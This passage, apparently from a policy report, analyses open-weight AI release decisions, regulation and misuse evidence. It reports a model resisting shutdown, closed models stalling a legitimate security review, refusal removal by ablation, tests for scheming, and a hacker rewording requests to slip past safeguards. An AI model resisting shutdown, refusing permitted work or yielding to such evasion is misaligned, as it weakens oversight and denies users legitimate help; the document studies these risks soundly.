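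The record also needs the attack budget that testers assumed, the models they used as a baseline, the limit they set in advance, the name of whoever approved the release, and the reasons of anyone on the team who argued against it. It should pay particular attention to uncertainty. Tse and colleagues say that estimates of remaining risk are less certain for open-weight models than for models behind a controlled service, because nobody can be sure how long the trained safeguards will last.

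### Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab published two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in July 2026. Neither was among the most capable models of the time, so the company mainly asked whether publishing them would add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed.

Its own tests had three parts. The first measured what the models knew about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could use that knowledge in realistic settings. The second covered a broad range of harmful requests, including tasks in which the model operated software. The third paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and sound. The pairing shows whether a model recognises danger or merely reacts to alarming words. Both models did about as well as other open-weight models on all three parts.

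Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for violations of the developer's rules for the model, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including children. FAR.AI tried to bring out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model detected it was being tested. The developer also ran a fine-tuning study to estimate the worst case. It concluded that releasing Inkling was "not likely to add material risk" beyond that of existing open-weight models.

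This process comes close to what the framework recommends. For the *green zone*, where a developer may publish the weights with only basic precautions, Tse and colleagues require the risk to be acceptable for uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned versions as well as for the original. A fine-tuning study is the right way to check this. How much the outside testing adds depends on whether "early access" included the weights, because only testers with the weights could repeat the fine-tuning and see whether more effort would have made the model more dangerous.

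The standard of "material" added risk measures only marginal risk, so it has the weakness described above. Thinking Machines Lab itself says that finding that a model doesn't advance the dangerous frontier is important but not sufficient. Under its wider plan, the lab also considers whether the outside world is ready for a release, and it may later publish a model that it holds back today.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

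On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It planned to use the time to test the model and strengthen its controls. During those two weeks, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects, and reported that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious or critical.

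The two-week delay gave partners a head start in finding flaws, but many organisations take longer than two weeks just to install a patch. It also allowed only ten working days for outside testing, half of what the European Union's code of practice normally calls for. Strengthening the model's controls could achieve even less. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. Anthropic later removed most of the model's refusals by ablation.

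Tse and colleagues praise Z.ai for giving security partners access first, then widening access, and publishing the weights only after safety evaluations and preparations were complete. Their only source is Z.ai's announcement of 14 August, made two weeks before the weights were due, so it is evidence of what the company planned but not of what the partners found or whether their findings changed anything. A model can also complete its safety evaluations without passing them.

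The most informative outside results came from CAISI and Anthropic in the second half of September, after the model was public. They were too late to affect the decision to publish it, but they could still help defenders and inform decisions about later models.

### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Tse and colleagues had left out loss of control because they saw no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. DeepSeek assigns each model a level in each area separately, so a model that is ordinary in biology can still face strict conditions because of its hacking ability. The table follows the account by 程 (2026) in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

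| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight reference model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above that model but below the frontier | Comparison with the red lines, strict safeguards, tests without service filters, consideration of a staged release, committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Comparison with the red lines must show a safety margin, which the company documents internally |

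Accounts differ on when DeepSeek must test a model without service filters. 程 lists this testing as a condition for L2. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, and TechNode both report that the requirement applies to every model the company considers publishing. 刘 also reports that the committee must approve open releases at L2 and above.

Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test and the best closed model scores 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 55 would be at L1, one that scores 70 at L2 and one that scores 85 at L3. If a competitor then publishes the weights of a model that scores 75, and DeepSeek updates its list of reference models, the model that scores 70 drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval. This is reasonable as a judgement of marginal risk, since attackers already have a better model. But it also means that how closely DeepSeek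 examines its own models depends partly on what the least cautious developer releases.

At L3, the safety margin is the distance between the estimated remaining risk and the red line. Its usefulness depends on how accurate the estimate is. If the red line is 40 on some scale of harm and the estimate is 30, the margin is 10. But if the estimate could be off by 15 in either direction, the real risk may already be over the line. 程 considers how to quantify such a margin an open problem.

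If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can suspend the release, switch to another version of the model or remove dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). Removing abilities is the least dependable option, since unlearning usually leaves knowledge that an attacker can recover. DeepSeek would have to repeat the worst-case tests on the changed model.

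The committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts. Most of its members therefore work for the company that wants to release the model. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek has not yet withheld a model under the policy. Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI* reports that the company plans to review the policy at least once a year.

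The policy commits DeepSeek to publishing more than before. In 2025 the company was testing its models for severe risks without announcing the results, according to South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says*. This was normal in China. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Actualno, found published safety results for only 3.6 per cent of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. DeepSeek must now use its model cards to state which risk areas it tested, summarise the results, including any from outside testers, and explain the decision to release.

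DeepSeek has also paid for an outside assessment. The consultancy Concordia AI says in its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) that it designed and ran the tests itself, that DeepSeek did not review or change the findings, and that the two agreed the fee in advance. These arrangements protect the findings from interference. Concordia found that the model sometimes resisted attempts to shut it down, as dnoticias.pt reported in *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (2026). It also found large safety improvements over the April version, but warned that malicious users with enough technical skill could get around them. But the assessment appeared in late November, more than three months after the August release, so its published findings can only help with the next model.

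### How the three compare

| | Inkling | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks before release | Four named organisations | Security partners that Z.ai selected | Model card must include any outside results |
| Who decides | The company | The company | An internal committee at L2 and above |
| What would stop release | Material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models | Unfinished evaluations or preparations | Unacceptable remaining risk, or no documented margin at L3 |
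| What the developer publishes | The areas tested, the testers and its conclusion | Test scores and a count of flaws found | Results and reasons, while the record of the margin stays internal |

Inkling has the best-documented testing of an actual release, and DeepSeek has the clearest rule for stopping one. A developer could combine them by giving named outsiders full access before release and telling them in advance which result would stop the release. The developer would still make the final decision. As Özcan and colleagues point out, outsiders have no way to verify that a company follows a voluntary safety framework or that the framework works.

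DeepSeek's policy agrees with Tse and colleagues' framework on many points, but this is weak evidence that either is right, because whoever wrote the policy had probably read the framework. DeepSeek's stated reasons for favouring open weights follow the framework's opening page almost phrase for phrase. The framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones by the risk that remains after safeguards, whereas DeepSeek sorts them into levels by how capable they are compared with other models.

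GLM-5.3's scores show how much DeepSeek's levels could depend on the choice of test. By Z.ai's own figures, the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known software flaws, which would put it at L3 for cyberattacks if those two were the reference models. It came behind both at writing exploits, which would put it at L2. CAISI's estimate that it was about four months behind the leading American models would also put it at L2. A company could therefore select its own level by waiting to see these scores before deciding which test to use.

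## Public rules and the dispute over restricting open weights

A company can change its release policy at any time, so some lawmakers want part of the decision to be set by law. As of December 2026, the European Union, the United States and China have no general ban on publishing a model's weights. The EU sets conditions, the US relies mostly on voluntary commitments, and China leaves the choice to companies but could overrule them.

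### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has regulated general-purpose AI models, which include large language models, since August 2025. Anyone who offers such a model in the EU must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Most developers must also write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The Act waives the documentation requirement if the weights and architecture are public and the licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model.

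The waiver doesn't cover models with *systemic risk*, those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Whether or not the weights are public, the developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could fine developers from August 2026, up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

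By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so a model that uses 104 billion parameters at a time, as Kimi K3.1 Pro does, would cross the limit after about 16 trillion tokens. OpenAI used 2.1 million processor-hours to train gpt-oss-120b. If each processor sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the total was roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the limit. The Commission can also designate a model below the limit as a systemic risk.

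These rules mostly don't apply to people who alter a model. The Commission's guidelines treat them as the developer of a new model only if the change took more than a third of the original training compute. For a model at the limit, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Anthropic's ablation of GLM-5.3-Flash or GLM-5.3 took about 2,200 processor-hours, which is roughly a thousandth of that amount, assuming the same processor speed. Someone who removes a model's refusals and republishes it would therefore have no obligations under this part of the Act.

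### The United States

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, advised against immediate restrictions on open weights. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged open models.

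The dispute over restricting open weights revived in July 2026, when Kimi K3 performed nearly as well as the leading American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. But Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that the US government had no detailed safety standards for American models.

In September, President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord built mainly on voluntary measures such as internal and external safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Congress was meanwhile considering a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). A Senate draft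 would have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

By 4 December, members of Congress had proposed three broader bills on frontier AI. The table is based on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Bill | Who would test models | What a developer would need before release |
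|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standard to meet |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Compliance with government safety standards |

All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Timing is especially important for open weights. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If open-weight models keep improving at their recent pace, they may be far more capable than today's closed models by then.

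None of the three is law. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with a Senate majority of 56 to 44, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. That majority is short of the 60 votes most bills need in the Senate, and of the two-thirds required in each house to override a veto. AP reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry.

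Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law's definition of release includes making a model available for others to copy or modify.

The federal government's most forceful action of 2026 was against closed models. On 12 June the Commerce Department required a licence for giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The order worked because Anthropic ran the models, and a developer that had already published the weights could not have complied.

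Other proposals would restrict who may use Chinese models. In November, two Republican committee chairmen in the House urged a ban on them in federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Their investigation found that Airbnb and DoorDash used Chinese models and that the coding company Anysphere had built its main model on one. Such a ban might protect agencies from a model with hidden faults, but it would not stop criminals from using the same model.

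### China

China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in China and don't specifically regulate the publication of weights. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government could stop a company from publishing, so it evidently didn't consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro have come out since he wrote.

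In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, which some observers took as an endorsement of open weights. Webster notes that Xi also called for security and controllability, and concludes that the government hasn't decided how to balance these with openness. Open releases bring China prestige and challenge expensive American services. They also suit companies that don't have enough chips to both serve users and train their next model.

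Webster thinks a cyber catastrophe blamed on a Chinese model could change the Chinese government's mind, as could proof that a model can help create a pathogen. He doubts that fear of dissidents would, because the authorities already monitor the platforms dissidents would need to reach people. Officials may expect American companies, which are about six months ahead, to run into new dangers first. That lead could give China time to react to a model that behaves dangerously on its own, but it would give less warning of misuse that requires a private copy, because the American companies keep their best models closed.

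### The case for openness

The main statement of this position is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter Nvidia published on 24 July with 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI soon joined them. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of the weights and modified versions are hard to trace, but they argue that a ban would be the wrong response.

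Their security argument is that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability to find flaws and rehearse attacks. Outsiders can examine an open model and develop safeguards for it, while a closed one may fail in ways they can't detect. If everyone depends on a few closed models, each is also a single point of failure. For example, the June export order, which came before the letter, cut off Anthropic's customers for nearly three weeks, whereas a company running its own copy of an open model could have carried on.

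The signatories also say that open weights lower costs and keep customers from depending on one supplier. The British-based bank Revolut says it cut its coding costs by 90 per cent when it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*. Some research experiments are impossible without access to the weights. Arditi's group, for example, could not have edited refusals out of 13 models through an ordinary chat service. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research.

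A broader argument for open release is that if people come to depend on AI for most of their work, whoever controls the models can set the terms. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* compares users who own their models to free yeomen and users who depend on a company to serfs. The post is nonetheless neutral on restrictions and expresses doubt that open release can last. Someone who accepts that open models cause more crime could still prefer them to letting a few companies decide what everyone may do with AI.

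Many signatories stand to gain from open weights. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, Microsoft rents out servers, and Hugging Face hosts the files. OpenAI's interests are more mixed, because it sells closed models and also publishes open ones. Axios reported that OpenAI had been warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models only days before it signed.

### The case for conditions

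Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In a statement on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also said that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would achieve little, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing models.

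Amodei's greatest worry was that authoritarian governments would build stronger AI than the US, whether or not they published it. His second was that people would misuse AI for cyberattacks and biological attacks. He thinks open weights may make this misuse more likely because safeguards are hard to apply, nobody can easily monitor use, and a release can't be undone. He proposed keeping advanced chips out of China, acting against large-scale distillation, and making safety tests mandatory for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

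He disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly from widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. Software companies, by contrast, can sometimes fix a flaw within days. Evidence that open models help in cybersecurity is therefore of little use in judging whether publishing a model with strong biological skills would be safe.

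In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI also accepts that open models have benefits, including for its own safety research, but shares Amodei's concern about dangerous models that nobody can monitor or withdraw. AISI, a government body with no model to sell, recommends a combination of precautions instead of a general ban.

Mandatory testing could still amount to a ban on publishing the most capable models. Attackers can remove an open model's refusals, so under a test that accounted for this, a model could pass only if it lacked the dangerous ability or if that ability added little to what attackers already had. Astral Codex Ten notes that Amodei praised only open models without dangerous capabilities, while the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking skills within a year. Anthropic found such skills in GLM-5.3 two months after his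 statement.

Anthropic would benefit if rules kept cheaper competitors off the market. It was worth $965 billion in May and was preparing to go public, according to Axios. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn of *regulatory capture*, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies. Lawfare cites a source close to the administration who said that leading labs or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months. The source is anonymous and named no company, so this is weak evidence against Anthropic.

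Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global to work. If only the US required it, American developers would have to hold back models while Chinese companies could publish similar ones. He thinks China might cooperate at least on biological weapons, since an engineered pandemic would threaten it too.

### How long the head start lasts

The strength of both positions depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. In July 2026, AISI put the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months. It describes this gap as time to prepare, because defenders can use the best closed models before attackers can download something similar.

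The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, and the longer figure comes mainly from a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it used only a few networks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the real gap may have been smaller.

Open models also cost less to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one full-length network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far, but an attacker could run it 71 times for the price of one Opus attempt.

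AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would match the large jumps in ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Epoch AI found that no open model had reached the level of Mythos or the later GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 then came close to Mythos Preview, which left defenders less than five months between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and the planned publication of GLM-5.3's weights. Fasano and colleagues say that trusted organisations used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. The benefit depends on how many of these flaws developers fixed, and how many users installed the fixes, before attackers had a comparable model.

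Comparing release dates can make open developers seem technically closer to closed developers than they are. In an August essay, *GLM-5.3*, the researcher Nathan Lambert notes that OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months to release a finished model, while Z.ai probably takes days. If a closed model is ready in January and released in April, and an equally good open model is ready in July and released in August, the open developer is six months behind, though the releases are only four months apart. Longer safety testing of closed models therefore shortens the defenders' head start unless defenders get access during the tests.

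### Evidence from defenders

In the best-known defensive use of an open model, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 when closed models' safeguards hindered its investigation of the July break-in. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the online education company Coursera, describes a similar problem in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*. His team asked Claude Code, running Fable 5, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, to check OpenWorker, the team's open-source agent, for security flaws. One stopped early and the other proposed switching to a weaker model. The team finished the review with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Ng was promoting OpenWorker and doesn't report how many flaws the open models found.

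Both cases show that safeguards on closed models can hinder legitimate defenders, but not that open weights are the only solution. OpenAI and Anthropic have programmes that give approved security staff fuller access, and Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for Mythos Preview, produced the 10,000 discoveries. But an organisation under attack may not have time to apply, and the company running the programme can turn it down. With an open model, the organisation can start work immediately and keep the evidence on its own machines.

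### Evidence from attackers

Criminals can also do a lot with closed models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker in Ethiopia who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. Across more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged only ten violations of their usage rules. The hacker claimed to be doing authorised security work and reworded any request that met resistance. Uren concludes that a model often can't distinguish a criminal from a professional tester without information about who authorised the work.

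Even weak safeguards may deter criminals if the provider keeps records. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers who used closed models risked exposing their methods and targets, because providers logged their activity. Open models with similar skills remove that risk. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that by June, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them. These discussions show interest in the model, but not how many attacks followed.

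In October 2026, a wave of newly disclosed flaws and reported hacks tested predictions about GLM-5.3. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, revisited his earlier claim that, more than a month after the model's weights came out, there was "little public evidence that much has changed". He had also argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. By 30 October he still largely stood by this, but he was nervous about it and thought "fine" understated the cost of the repairs ahead. Lambert has helped build open models at the Allen Institute for AI, so he is not a neutral observer.

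The October attacks can't all count as evidence against open weights. The most serious flaw was in PHP, a programming language behind most websites. Researchers found it with GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, according to *The Hackening*, a post on the blog thezvi. Amazon reported that attackers were already exploiting it on 17 October, four days before the planned disclosure. It is unclear how the attackers found it.

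A lack of public evidence is also less reassuring for open models than for closed ones, because OpenAI or Anthropic can search its records after an attack, but nobody keeps such records for a private copy of GLM-5.3. If investigators had a one in 20 chance of publicly linking each attack to a particular open model, there would be a 36 per cent chance that they had linked none after 20 separate attacks.

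The evidence is much clearer for sexual images of children. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, reported nearly 3,000 illegal AI-generated images on a single dark-web forum. Offenders were running openly available image generators on their own computers, where no company could detect them, and had fine-tuned some to depict particular victims. Image generators are not language models, but these cases show that people modify open models for serious crimes that a count of hacking incidents would not include.

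### What authorities can still control after release

Hosting sites can delete altered models, respond to reports and require users to log in, but these measures don't affect private copies. Lawmakers can also target people who keep or distribute a harmful version. In 2025 the British government proposed making it a crime to possess or distribute AI tools designed to generate sexual images of children. Such a law would give police grounds to act before they find an illegal image.

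Cloud companies have some influence over who uses the largest open models, because these models need expensive servers that most attackers would have to rent. They can check customers' identities, keep payment records and close accounts. Businesses that run open models for paying customers can also add filters and logs. According to Webster, Moonshot and Alibaba seek a share of these businesses' revenue, and the revenue-sharing contracts could also require safeguards. These controls weaken as smaller models become more capable. Uren advises governments to prepare for a time when anyone can run a model as capable as Mythos on a desktop computer.

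Liability could encourage developers to be more careful before a release. The SAFE AI Act would make them liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. That description more clearly covers an agent that breaks into a computer on its own than one that does so on a criminal's orders. EU countries must apply new product liability rules to software by 9 December 2026. The rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and can shift responsibility to someone who substantially modifies a product. Victims may still struggle to identify an anonymous modifier or collect money from a foreign company.

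Export controls can't retrieve published weights, but limits on chips may slow the training of the next model. Better defences work against every model, including those already released. In his August essay, Lambert called for governments or industry groups to lead preparations across all software, because he expected strong hacking abilities to spread regardless of what any one company did. In biology, the equivalent work includes screening DNA orders and preparing to make vaccines faster.

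Astral Codex Ten predicts that governments will restrict open weights only after a first disaster, and considers this tolerable because early disasters will probably be small. A model that doubles the effectiveness of biological attacks should come before one that multiplies it by a thousand, and the first deaths would prompt a ban. The main weakness in this argument, which the essay acknowledges, is that such attacks are rare and AI is advancing quickly, so a small disaster may not happen in time to prompt the ban. Even a quick ban would cover only unpublished models, and attackers could go on fine-tuning the copies they already had.
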